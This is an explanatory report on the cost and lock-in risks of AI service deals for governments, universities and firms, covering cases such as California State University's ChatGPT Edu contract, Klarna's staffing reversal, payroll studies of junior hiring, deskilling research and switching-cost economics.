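Federal agencies had taken a free offer from a technology company before. In the early 2020s, after cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran, the Biden administration asked large technology companies to help strengthen the government's defences. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a free security upgrade. Agencies that kept the upgrade after the free period had to pay for it. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, a ProPublica article, Dudley (2026) presents this episode as a warning about the OneGov deals.

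The sequence is the same, but security software is harder to give up than a chatbot. It protects every account and device, so an agency has to install and test a replacement before removing the old product, or be exposed in between. Employees can use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini side by side and stop using one of them at short notice. Competition also limited what AI companies could charge at renewal, which wasn't true of upgrades to Microsoft's own software.

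Google's offer resembles Microsoft's most closely. Agencies that use Gemini for Government can connect it to their files and have staff build agents on Google's platform, and they would probably have to rebuild those agents to move elsewhere. Google can also wait to charge more, because offering Gemini for 47 cents an agency is a trivial expense next to its advertising business. Each time Google extends the offer while OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the token, agencies have a reason to move more work to Gemini before they know what it will cost.

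### Other governments

OpenAI's new agreement also lets state, local and tribal governments buy at half price, and the company says about 23 million people have access. A small town can therefore get the same discount as a federal department without negotiating. The town may be less able than the department to track usage, and a few employees running agents could use up a noticeable part of its technology budget.

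In July 2025 the British government announced a partnership with Google Cloud that included free digital training for up to 100,000 civil servants. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, which looks at British and European public spending on AI, focuses less on price than on who controls the systems and how companies handle people's data. Free training has no renewal date on which the price can jump, but civil servants who learned on Google's products are more likely to ask for them when their department next buys software.

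## What have schools and universities built on free or discounted AI?

AI companies have offered schools and universities much the same deal they offered federal agencies, with access for everyone at a small fraction of the usual price per person. Universities have mostly used these deals to provide chatbots. Several were cutting staff at the same time, but there is little evidence that AI replaced the people who left.

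### The offers in late 2026

Google includes its Gemini assistant free in the education version of Workspace, its office software. In August 2025 it offered college students in the US and a few other countries a free year of its paid AI plan. OpenAI made a version of ChatGPT free for American school teachers that November. Anthropic has sold Claude to whole campuses since April 2025, starting with Northeastern University, the London School of Economics and Champlain College.

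The largest deals are for ChatGPT Edu, a university version of ChatGPT with stronger privacy protection. The table compares two of these deals with the free offers.

| Offer | Price | Who is covered | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for US school teachers | Free | Verified teachers | June 2027 |
| Google's paid plan for students | Free for 12 months | Students who signed up in autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
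| ChatGPT Edu, California State University | $13 million a year | Up to 675,000 people | Mid-2029, unless the university cancels earlier |
| ChatGPT Edu, University of California | $1.2 million a year | About 565,000 people | 1 December 2027 |

OpenAI has been splitting ChatGPT Edu into a cheap basic service and metered access to advanced models. At the University of Connecticut, a fixed price used to cover both basic and advanced models. According to UConn's *Upcoming Changes to ChatGPT Edu Subscriptions* (2026), from 1 July it covers basic models and a few advanced features, and users pay in credits each time they use the advanced models. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* describes a similar change. The price of a staff licence fell from $240 to $144 a year, but only the basic models are unlimited. Each user gets 100 credits a week for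 advanced models, coding help and extra research queries.

The University of California's new system-wide deal goes furthest. Faisal (2026), in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*, reports that the $1.2 million fee covers the basic models, while credits for advanced ones cost extra, at a 20% discount. The fee is about 18 cents a month for each person covered, which may be enough to cover the provider's cost. On GPT-6 Luna, a question as long as those in the federal agency example costs about a tenth of a cent at list price. If the university's basic model is about as cheap, 18 cents pays for more than 150 such questions a month, and many of the people covered will never open an account.

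### What California State University paid

California State University has 22 campuses, about 470,000 students and 63,000 staff. In January 2025 it signed an 18-month, $16.92 million contract with OpenAI without seeking competing bids. It bought 40,000 licences for the first six months and 500,000 for the next twelve.

The price per licence understates what the CSU system paid OpenAI per user, because many people never used their licences. More than 140,000 people had activated accounts by September 2025, according to The Orion, the student newspaper at the Chico campus. Torres (2026) reported in *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* that a year later about 47% of students and staff had done so. That is roughly 250,000 people.

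| Period | Annual or part-year price | People counted | Cost per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.92 million | 40,000 licences | $8.00 |
| July 2025–June 2026 | $15 million | 500,000 licences | $2.50 |
| July 2025–June 2026 | $15 million | 140,000 accounts activated by September | $8.93 |
| From July 2026 | $13 million | 675,000 licences | $1.60 |
| From July 2026 | $13 million | about 250,000 activated accounts | $4.33 |

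An activated account isn't necessarily in use, so the cost per regular user is higher still. Even so, Cal State paid less than most. A UC Davis licence cost $20 a month, later cut to $12. Starbridge, a database of public contracts, lists a University of Maryland order for 1,000 ChatGPT Enterprise users at $30 a month each.

Part of Cal State's discount probably came from getting a more limited version of ChatGPT Edu. Under the 2025 order form, it could upgrade chosen users to the "standard" version for another $5.50 a month each. That would raise the monthly price per licence from $2.50 to $8, the same as Cal State had paid in the first six months.

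Whether OpenAI loses money on the renewed contract depends on which models people use. If GPT-6.2 Astra costs 30% of its list price to serve, $4.33 covers about 157 questions a month from each activated account, or five a day. At Luna's list price, the same amount covers more than 3,700 questions a month. OpenAI could lose money on a department that uses Astra all day. Metering the advanced models, as at UConn, passes that risk to the university.

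### The renewal

Cal State renewed its ChatGPT contract with OpenAI in May 2026 for three years. LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* reports that the university can cancel each year with advance notice, and that students can keep their accounts for up to a year after graduating.

The renewal cut the price per licence by more than a third. Cal State was already partly protected against a price rise, because the 2025 contract required OpenAI to keep the price at $30 a year per licence if Cal State renewed for at least half as many licences. It could have bought 250,000 licences, about the number of accounts people had activated, for $7.5 million a year. It chose to pay $5.5 million more for enough licences to cover everyone. With the smaller order, it would have had to decide who got a licence, and equal access was one of its main reasons for buying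 ChatGPT.

The 2025 contract gave weaker protection against cuts to the service itself. OpenAI promised that Cal State's service would never permanently fall below what other ChatGPT Education customers received, but that doesn't help if OpenAI cuts the service for all of them. If an update materially reduced what the product could do, Cal State could leave on 30 days' notice and get back the unused part of its fee, which is useful only if a university has another service to switch to.

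California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* gives several reasons for staying with OpenAI. It lists data privacy first and continuity second, with the aim of "preventing the need to essentially start from scratch with a new service". Price comes after both, although the closest rival had quoted $8 per user per month, five times OpenAI's price. The university was already citing the difficulty of switching after only 18 months, with fewer than half of accounts activated.

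### What faculty objected to

In January 2026 opponents delivered a petition asking Cal State not to renew ChatGPT Edu. They argued that it was a commercial product not designed by educators, that its answers were unreliable, and that it let students avoid the work of learning. Local News Matters (2026) also quotes Martha Lincoln, an anthropologist at San Francisco State, who worried about reports of psychological harm to users. She said the university implied that the chatbot was safe by handing it out.

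Others objected to how the university had bought it. *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public, quotes a December 2024 planning document that called the partnership "a huge branding opp[ortunity]". After the renewal, *Paying the Costs of AI Centrism* (Lincoln and Kenney, 2026) called the partnership costly and counterproductive to the university's mission. In October, students at San Diego State joined the protests, according to *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (Hyson, 2026).

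The university replied that its advisory committee of students, faculty and staff had unanimously recommended renewing the contract. Its chief information officer, Ed Clark, said the petition didn't reflect opinion on the campuses, because majorities of students and faculty surveyed said AI had helped their learning and work. Some faculty agreed with him, including Zach Justus, a communications professor at Chico, who said that without the contract only better-off students would have the premium version.

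The survey supports both sides of the debate over Cal State's ChatGPT contract, because it had more than 94,000 respondents but no question on whether the university should buy ChatGPT. About 64% of students said AI had affected their learning positively, but about 65% doubted that it benefited education overall. While 84% of students used ChatGPT, most of them used the free version and only about a quarter used the university's. Most student users would therefore notice no difference if the contract ended, although those who moved to personal accounts would lose the university's privacy terms.

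Faculty at the University of California objected mainly to how the university reached its deal with OpenAI. The Academic Council, which speaks for the faculty, asked the president on 30 October 2026 for proper consultation. According to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026), council members learned of the final decision an hour before the public announcement. The university answered that people on its campuses were already using AI, and that the deal lets them do so on terms the university negotiated.

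### Did AI replace anyone?

Cal State bought ChatGPT while its campuses were cutting jobs. A faculty petition hosted by Action Network reports that Sonoma State laid off 46 faculty members and closed six departments in January 2025, and that San Francisco State lost 615 lecturers in two years. An essay published by the American Association of University Professors says San Francisco State also proposed laying off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track professors.

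The evidence shows only that the cuts and the AI rollout happened together, and the dates make it unlikely that AI caused the early cuts. Sonoma State announced its layoffs in the month Cal State signed the contract, before students had accounts. Many of San Francisco State's lecturers must have left even earlier. The campuses had a more direct reason to cut, since they were preparing for a $375 million reduction in state funding, which the 2025 budget later lowered to $144 million, according to California State University. Cal State also said it had no plans to replace faculty with AI.

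A fairer complaint is that the money could have paid for staff. At $130,000 a year for salary and benefits, $13 million would fund 100 posts. That sum is 9% of the $144 million reduction but about 0.15% of Cal State's total budget, which The Orion put at $8.5 billion in 2024–25. Cancelling the contract would have saved some jobs but offset little of the reduction.

None of these cases involves a university replacing a tutoring centre, library desk or advising office with a chatbot, but that could still happen. Cal State lists transcript processing among the tasks AI could help with, and says the next phase of its AI strategy involves "deeper institutional integration". Zinshteyn (2026) reported in *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* that faculty have sought formal protection against replacement. Administrative offices deserve at least as much attention, because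 a university that stops training people to evaluate transcripts would find it hard to cancel the software that does it.

### When Google ended unlimited storage

Universities have already seen one large free offer shrink. In 2014 Google began giving education customers unlimited online storage, and many moved staff email, student work and research data onto it. In February 2021 Google announced that each institution would instead get a shared pool of 100 terabytes. The limit applied to existing customers from July 2022, which gave them about 17 months' notice.

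The 100-terabyte pool gave a university of 40,000 people 2.5 gigabytes each, a sixth of what Google gives each free personal account. Google's top education plan cost $5 per student a year and added 20 gigabytes to the pool for each licence, so 40,000 licences cost $200,000 a year and raised the pool to 900 terabytes. A university that stored 2,000 terabytes would still have had to delete or move more than half of its data.

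Universities set quotas for each person, shrank or closed the accounts of former students, and told research groups to move large datasets elsewhere. Much of the burden was the time people spent sorting old files, which is hard to total because nobody was billed for it. Moving to Microsoft, the obvious competitor, brought little relief, since in 2023 it announced a 100-terabyte storage pool for its own education customers, starting the next year.

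Google kept its basic service free and charged for heavy use, and OpenAI is now doing the same with ChatGPT Edu. Stored files accumulate, and a university has to move all of them before it can leave. Most chatbot conversations are worthless a week later, so for now a chatbot is much easier to give up. That will be less true for campuses that build course assistants or office procedures on one company's product.

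### Annual budgets and future customers

Universities usually set their budgets before the academic year begins, which makes usage-based billing hard to plan for. When UConn issued its notice in mid-June 2026, two weeks before the new charges began, it was still working out how to budget for them.

If a college budgets for the year by multiplying July's spending on credits by twelve, and use then grows by 10% a month, the money will run out in March and covering the whole year would cost 78% more than planned. A company could move money from another project, but a public college may have to limit students' access before final exams, when they need it most. Schools face a similar problem with the free teacher offer, which ends in June 2027, because many districts will have to plan the next school year before they know what the replacement costs.

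Students take their habits to work, which gives AI providers a reason to keep prices low for education that doesn't apply to most customers. Cal State awards nearly half of California's bachelor's degrees, and its graduates get free access for a year after graduation, when many start their first jobs. OpenAI will also work with the University of California's career centres to teach students to use AI in job applications.

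Graduates' own subscriptions probably don't justify a large subsidy. If 100,000 people graduate each year and 5% of them pay $20 a month, OpenAI earns $1.2 million a year from each graduating class, less than a tenth of Cal State's annual fee. Graduates who persuade an employer to buy ChatGPT could bring in much more, though nobody outside OpenAI can easily measure how much. Most Cal State students were already using the free version, so many would have gone on to use ChatGPT at work without any contract.

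LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that California's community colleges and the University of California are both discussing expanding their own AI systems to save money and reduce data security risks. A campus server is unlikely to beat OpenAI's price of 18 cents a month per person for basic chat. It has a better chance on the heavy use that universities now pay for in credits, provided enough people share the machines to keep them busy.

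## What do institutions lose when they replace staff with AI services?

An institution that replaces staff with an AI service loses in-house capacity, meaning the staff, skills, systems and records it would need to do the work itself. It has to rebuild that capacity before it can cancel the service. If California State University cancelled ChatGPT, by contrast, its staff would go on teaching classes and checking transcripts much as before.

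### What in-house capacity consists of

Suppose a town council has given all of its planning enquiries to an AI service and now wants to handle them itself again. It needs trained officers, whom it can probably hire within months if other councils employ people with the same qualification. It also needs its records of past decisions and working software for searching them. Both are easy to restore if someone has kept them up to date, but much harder if the council stopped paying for the software and the only record of the last three years is a chatbot's log.

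Unwritten knowledge takes a long time to recover. An officer who has reviewed building plans for a decade knows which streets flood and which builders' drawings need a second look. Nobody needed to write this down, so a replacement has to learn it one case at a time.

Losing the supply of juniors takes longest to repair, because trainees need years to become experienced officers. A council that stops taking trainees may not notice the effect while its senior staff remain. When they retire, it can hire from neighbouring councils, unless those councils stopped taking trainees too. A fall in the hiring of young people can therefore do more lasting damage than layoffs of the same size, because for a year or two after layoffs a firm can rehire the people it let go.

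### When would a firm go back?

A firm has ten support staff, who cost it $600,000 a year. It replaces seven of them with an AI service at $150,000 a year and keeps three, at $180,000, for the difficult cases. Its annual costs fall by $270,000, to $330,000.

The new arrangement would cost as much as the old one if the AI bill rose to $420,000, or 2.8 times its starting level. If the firm had known the bill would settle above $420,000, it would have done better to keep its staff.

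Once the seven have left, the calculation changes. Recruiting and training their replacements costs $140,000, and the firm wants to recover that within two years, so going back costs an extra $70,000 a year. It will stay with the AI service until

AI bill + $180,000 = $600,000 + $70,000

which puts the limit at $490,000, or about 3.3 times the starting bill.

When its annual AI bill is between $420,000 and $490,000, the firm pays more than its old team cost but has no reason to leave. At a bill of $480,000, for example, it spends $660,000 a year, compared with $600,000 before the change, but going back would cost $670,000 a year for the first two years. Because of this lock-in, a provider that knew the firm's costs could charge up to $70,000 a year above the break-even bill of $420,000 without losing the customer.

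The $140,000 for rehiring probably understates the cost of going back to staff, because the firm has to keep paying for the AI service while new staff learn the job. If that takes six months, the two-year cost of going back is $840,000 in salaries, $140,000 for rehiring and half a year's AI bill. Staying with the service costs two years' AI bills, so the two options cost the same when the annual bill is about $653,000.

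| The firm's situation | AI bill at which staff are cheaper | Multiple of the starting bill |
|---|---|---|
| Still has its ten staff | $420,000 | 2.8 |
| Has to rehire seven | $490,000 | 3.3 |
| Has to rehire seven and pay for both for three months | $560,000 | 3.7 |
| Has to rehire seven and pay for both for six months | $653,000 | 4.4 |

Even a large price rise might not make the original decision a mistake, because the firm keeps what it saved before the rise. After one year of paying $150,000, it is $270,000 ahead. If the bill then rose to $490,000 and stayed there, the firm would take nearly four years to lose what it had saved.

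AI bills can triple. Pylon's Anthropic bill was on course to rise 3.5-fold, although Pylon was not using Claude to replace a team like this one. When a bill triples, the cause is more likely to be new billing terms or heavier use than a higher price for the same work.

Poor service could erase the saving much sooner. If the firm has 20,000 customers who each bring in $200 of profit a year, losing 1,350 of them, just under 7%, would cancel the $270,000 saving before the AI bill rose at all.

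### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

The best-known company to reverse its replacement of staff with AI is Klarna, which did so because of quality. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, froze hiring in 2023, and its headcount fell from 3,800 to 2,000 as people left, according to Gizmodo. Its customer-service assistant, built on OpenAI's models, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month in early 2024, about two thirds of all its chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 agents.

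In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and lowered quality as a result. Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna would hire freelance customer-service agents but would still not replace other employees who left. The new agents were part of an "Uber-type" pilot of remote work. McKay, in *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*, says they will eventually replace the company's outsourced agents. Klarna was therefore already buying much of its human support from contractors, so it could bring people back more easily than a firm that had to rebuild a department.

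Klarna's own measurements had not shown a problem. Outsource Accelerator reported 82% faster response times and 25% fewer repeat issues, with the assistant still handling about two thirds of enquiries. In these easily collected measures, a customer who gives up on a chatbot and never returns can look the same as one whose problem it solved.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that 45 customer-service jobs were redundant, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. It said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. On 21 August the bank apologised, said it had not properly considered everything relevant to the decision, and offered the 45 people their jobs back.

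The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have raised doubts about replacing 45 people, since it comes to about nine calls per person each working day. If an agent takes 40 calls a day, the bot had freed up about ten people. The bank could correct the mistake easily because the staff hadn't been away long enough for it to lose what they knew.

Neither company gave the price of AI as a reason, and price doesn't explain why so many executives regret their cuts. In early 2025, Orgvue surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders and found that 39% had made employees redundant because of AI, and that 55% of those thought they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. The 55% may be somewhat high, because Orgvue sells workforce-planning software meant to prevent such mistakes. But AI bills in early 2025 were mostly too small and too stable to have caused that much regret.

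These reversals reflect the AI of 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a lot since. A firm that made the same cuts today might have less reason to complain about quality, and so would keep the service longer. By the time a price rise led it to consider rebuilding its old team, more of that team's knowledge would be gone.

### Where the change held

Klarna reversed only part of its plan. According to the online handbook *Building an Agentic Enterprise*, the company's AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents by November 2025, up from 700, and had saved roughly $60 million. The handbook calls the May announcement a calibration, not a retreat. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a service in which AI answers easy questions and people, some of them recruited from Klarna's own users, help valued customers.

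At the example firm's cost of $20,000 per person, rehiring 853 agents would cost Klarna about $17 million, less than a third of what it says it has saved. Klarna would also have to pay their wages, so it has little reason to rehire them at today's AI prices, but it could afford to if its AI bill rose sharply.

Salesforce, which sells business software, made a bigger cut. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 as AI agents took over conversations with customers. The company said it had moved hundreds of those people to other work. Salesforce also sells such agents, so it has a strong reason to present the change as a success. It is less exposed to price increases than most customers because it makes its own agent software, although it still has to pay for the underlying models.

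### Hiring fewer juniors

The best evidence on whether institutions in general are losing capacity comes from payroll records, since the experience of individual companies can't settle that question. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the American payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divides them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

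The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the group most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs ended at 89% of its starting level, about 19% lower than the 110% it would have reached if it had kept pace with the other jobs.

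The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Separations fell for young workers in both kinds of job, and by at least as much in the exposed ones. An institution can lose its supply of juniors this way without announcing a layoff or paying redundancy costs, so there is no obvious point at which someone asks whether it should let that happen.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that juniors suffer first because AI is good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced staff also have tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Juniors acquire this tacit knowledge while doing the codified work, so an institution that hands that work to AI saves a junior's salary now but lacks a senior employee later.

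The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with that in the least exposed fifth. The paper does not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of it may come from differences between occupations that are unrelated to AI, and the estimates depend on which of these differences are accounted for.

| What the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth |
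|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Exposure to higher interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, not clearly different from zero |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, and the change is hard to interpret. If employers wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the unadjusted estimate overstates AI's effect. But AI may reduce hiring by doing the work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT existed, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

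Remote work is the main rival explanation. *The Broken Ladder*, a study by Lambert and Schindler described in HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, covers 243 million new hires in four English-speaking economies between 2017 and 2025. Jobs that people can do from home are often also exposed to AI. When Lambert and Schindler separated the two factors, the effect of remote work remained and most of the AI effect disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure of remote work for the 15.2-point estimate in the table, and most of their gap remained. The two teams used different data and periods, so the disagreement is unresolved. Under either explanation, fewer juniors are learning the work, which could leave institutions short of experienced staff in 2035.

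Canadian evidence gives more reason to doubt that AI is responsible for the decline in youth hiring. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not a job was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker for employees aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. A Statistics Canada study of hiring, published in November 2026, found little evidence that AI caused the decline, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

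Signal49 Research's *AI on the Horizon* reports that almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI saw no change in their number of employees. But Signal49's own research found that employers who adopt AI are more likely to cut junior roles than other roles. Business Data Lab (2026) notes that Canadian youth unemployment averaged about 13.8% in 2025, which is close to its 35-year average, but that it rose to that level without a recession, which is unusual.

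The evidence from France falls between the two. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. This fits the American pattern of reduced hiring and few layoffs.

### Cutting staff before the AI is ready

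Executives report much larger staffing changes than payroll data show. In December 2025 Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives around the world for the *Harvard Business Review*. In anticipation of what AI would do, 39% had made small or moderate staff cuts, 21% had made large ones and 29% were hiring fewer people than usual. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use.

If those answers are accurate, many firms gave up capacity before they could replace it. In the break-even example, this would mean letting the seven people go when the AI service could do the work of only two or three, so there would be no saving even before a price rise.

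There are reasons to discount the answers, though. A firm that let three people go counts the same as one that let 300 go, and firms look better to shareholders if they blame layoffs on AI rather than weak sales. The Globe and Mail cites an American study that attributed fewer than 5% of layoffs in 2025 to AI, and notes that Amazon said it cut staff because it had hired too many people during the pandemic. Some of the capacity that firms say they lost to AI would have been lost anyway.

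### Do people who keep their jobs lose their skills?

An institution can keep all its staff and still lose the ability to work without AI if the staff get out of practice. The most direct evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to detect polyps at the end of 2021. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how well the same doctors did without it.

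In the three months before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, on examinations without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The central estimate is that doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients per hundred, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study involved 19 experienced doctors, and the patients before and after were different people. The clinics were also busier. Doctors did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including 734 with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and doctors in a hurry find less. Detection with AI was about 25%, below the earlier 28%, although trials usually find that these tools raise it. This suggests that something besides skill had changed, either the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time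 for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose an ability, so AI seems unlikely to explain the full 6-point drop.

For people who are still learning, the evidence comes from randomised experiments, which rule out that kind of problem. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group had learned less and finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

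Quiz scores varied widely with how participants used the assistant. Those who had it write the code for them scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain things, or wrote the code themselves and asked it questions, scored 65% or more. Few participants used each approach, and they chose their approach themselves, so some of the difference may reflect how keen they were to learn. They took the quiz straight after the task, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last through months of real work.

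Bastani and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a larger study of nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot got 48% better marks during practice than students without one, but 17% worse marks when they later sat an exam on their own. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers raised practice marks by 127% and did not measurably lower exam marks.

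AI may harm learning less in workplaces than in experiments, because people use it for only part of the day. *Does AI help young workers learn—or just work faster?* (LaSalle, 2026) describes a study at the University of Montreal in which 26 professionals aged 22 to 35 logged their AI use for a week and were then interviewed. They used AI for a small share of their daily tasks, both to gain knowledge and to save time, and the results varied with their working environment. The participants judged their own learning, and the programmers' quiz results suggest that such judgments should be treated with caution.

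None of these researchers followed people for years or tested an organisation. A support team that hands its routine cases to AI will probably get slower at handling them, but nobody has measured how much slower or how quickly the team would recover with practice.

### The case for giving up capacity

Institutions have always given up the ability to do some things for themselves. Most firms can't generate their own electricity, and many couldn't run next month's payroll if their payroll provider disappeared. They accepted this because specialists did the work better or more cheaply, and few regret it.

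Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue that AI strengthens the case for outsourcing. In fields where knowledge changes fast, such as medicine, law and software, a firm has to keep rewriting its procedures. A specialist supplier can spread that expense over many clients, so buying the work becomes cheaper than maintaining the skill in-house. Their argument is theoretical, and they founded a company that builds systems for firms of this kind, but the point about spreading costs is sound. If a council keeps three planning officers in practice while an AI service does their work, it is paying for training that loses value every year.

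On price alone, the firm in the support example was right to let all seven staff go rather than keep two in reserve. The reserve would have cost $120,000 a year (44% of the saving), or $600,000 over five years. Rehiring all seven and paying the highest bill in the table for six months of overlap would cost about $467,000, and the firm would pay that only if the price rise came. Even with the reserve, it would then have to find five more people.

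That conclusion depends on being able to buy the skill back, which Klein and Wieczorek also accept in part. They cite economist Oliver Williamson's older argument that firms do better to keep work in-house when it depends on investments useful only to one buyer and seller, because otherwise either side can exploit the other once the money is spent. A firm loses little by giving up support agents who reset passwords, because they are easy to replace. But a city can't hire a replacement for the one person who understands how its 30-year-old benefits system treats backdated claims, and a service that seemed like a bargain when the city let that person retire may no longer be one when the contract is renewed.

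## How hard is it to leave an AI provider?

An institution that has let its staff go can still move its work to another AI company, usually for far less than it would cost to rehire. A software team can sometimes switch in an afternoon. The US Department of Defense took about seven months after it was ordered in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's Claude. The harder it is for customers to switch, the more a provider can charge above its rivals' prices without losing them.

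### Why sellers discount first and charge later

Economists call the expense of changing suppliers a switching cost. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces it to any investment a customer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with another, such as learning a software package. In the standard theory, sellers can't commit to future prices, so they compete hard for new customers and then charge them more.

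Suppose Halyard and an identical rival can each serve a school district at a cost of $100,000 a year, and changing provider would cost the district $30,000 in setup and retraining. In the second year, the district's provider can charge just under $130,000, because the rival would lose money charging less than $100,000 and the district would also have to pay for the move. Both companies know in the first year that the winner will make that extra $30,000, so they bid the first price down to $70,000.

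| Situation | Year 1 price | Year 2 price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Switching cost of $30,000 | $70,000 | $130,000 | $200,000 |
| Switching cost of $30,000, and serving costs fall to $40,000 in year 2 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $140,000 |

In the second row, the price jumps by 86%, but the district pays no more over two years than it would have without the switching cost, because the early discount exactly offsets the later mark-up. In the third row, the price stays the same, but in the second year the district pays 75% more than its provider's costs. Because the cost of AI has fallen so fast, a steady price is weak evidence that customers are free to leave.

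Customers usually fare worse in real markets than in this example. According to Klemperer, switching costs raise sellers' overall profits in most theoretical models, partly because buyers who expect a lasting relationship respond less to today's price. He adds that the empirical evidence on this is limited. The low first price also distorts decisions. A district paying $70,000 will build more of its work around the service than it would have at $100,000, much as people buy too fancy a printer when the maker sells printers at a low price and earns its money on ink.

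New customers can break the pattern. Suppose Halyard must charge everyone the same price and its rival charges $110,000. Existing customers would pay Halyard up to $140,000 to avoid moving, while new ones choose the cheaper company. With 20 existing and 20 potential new customers, Halyard makes a profit of $800,000 by charging $140,000 and keeping only the existing ones, but about $400,000 by undercutting the rival. With 80 potential new customers, undercutting makes about $1 million. Halyard keeps its price down only while new customers outnumber existing ones by more than three to one. Fewer would be enough if it also counted their future spending.

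Fast market growth helps explain why AI developers have kept cutting list prices, which suggests that they will show less restraint as growth slows. Prices are also limited by the chance that a new company will undercut them. But Klemperer notes that the pattern of discounting first and charging more later is clearest when sellers negotiate prices with each customer separately. A large institution with a private discount may therefore be more exposed to a price increase at renewal than a small firm paying the published rate.

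*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), the standard long survey, describes the same competition for customers through introductory offers. The theory doesn't specify how large switching costs are in any particular market. OpenAI cut California State University's price at renewal even though the university gave continuity as a reason for staying.

### Getting used to one model

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the two-period theory to AI. A developer sells access to its model to a company, the deployer, that builds a product on it. A cheaper rival appears in the second period. By using the first model, the deployer learns where it fails and how to get good work from it, which makes that model cheaper to adapt next time. The developer also chooses its openness, meaning how much technical information and how many tools it publishes.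 Openness helps the deployer now, but some of what the deployer learns from the published material will also help it adapt the rival's model.

The deployer stays in the second period if

k × Q ≥ η

where Q is how much it used the first model, k is how strongly use lowers the later cost of adapting that model, and η is the developer's openness. The developer has three sensible strategies. With "Harvest" it charges a high fee, publishes everything and lets the customer go. With "Defend" it keeps the high fee but publishes less. With "Dominate" it charges a low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily enough to stay even though the developer publishes a lot.

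The numbers from one of the paper's illustrations, put into its formulas, give the developer these profits over the two periods, in arbitrary units.

| Strength of learning, k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 |

As learning gets stronger, the best strategy changes from Harvest to Defend to Dominate, and openness falls from 1.5 to 0.33, then rises to 1.29. A low price can therefore be a sign that the developer expects customers to become attached. Lock-in weakens if the deployer can take its experience to another provider, for example because its tests work on any model.

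Xu and colleagues also find that a government subsidy for using AI can leave the customer paying more, because the developer sometimes responds by publishing less and raising its fee by more than the subsidy.

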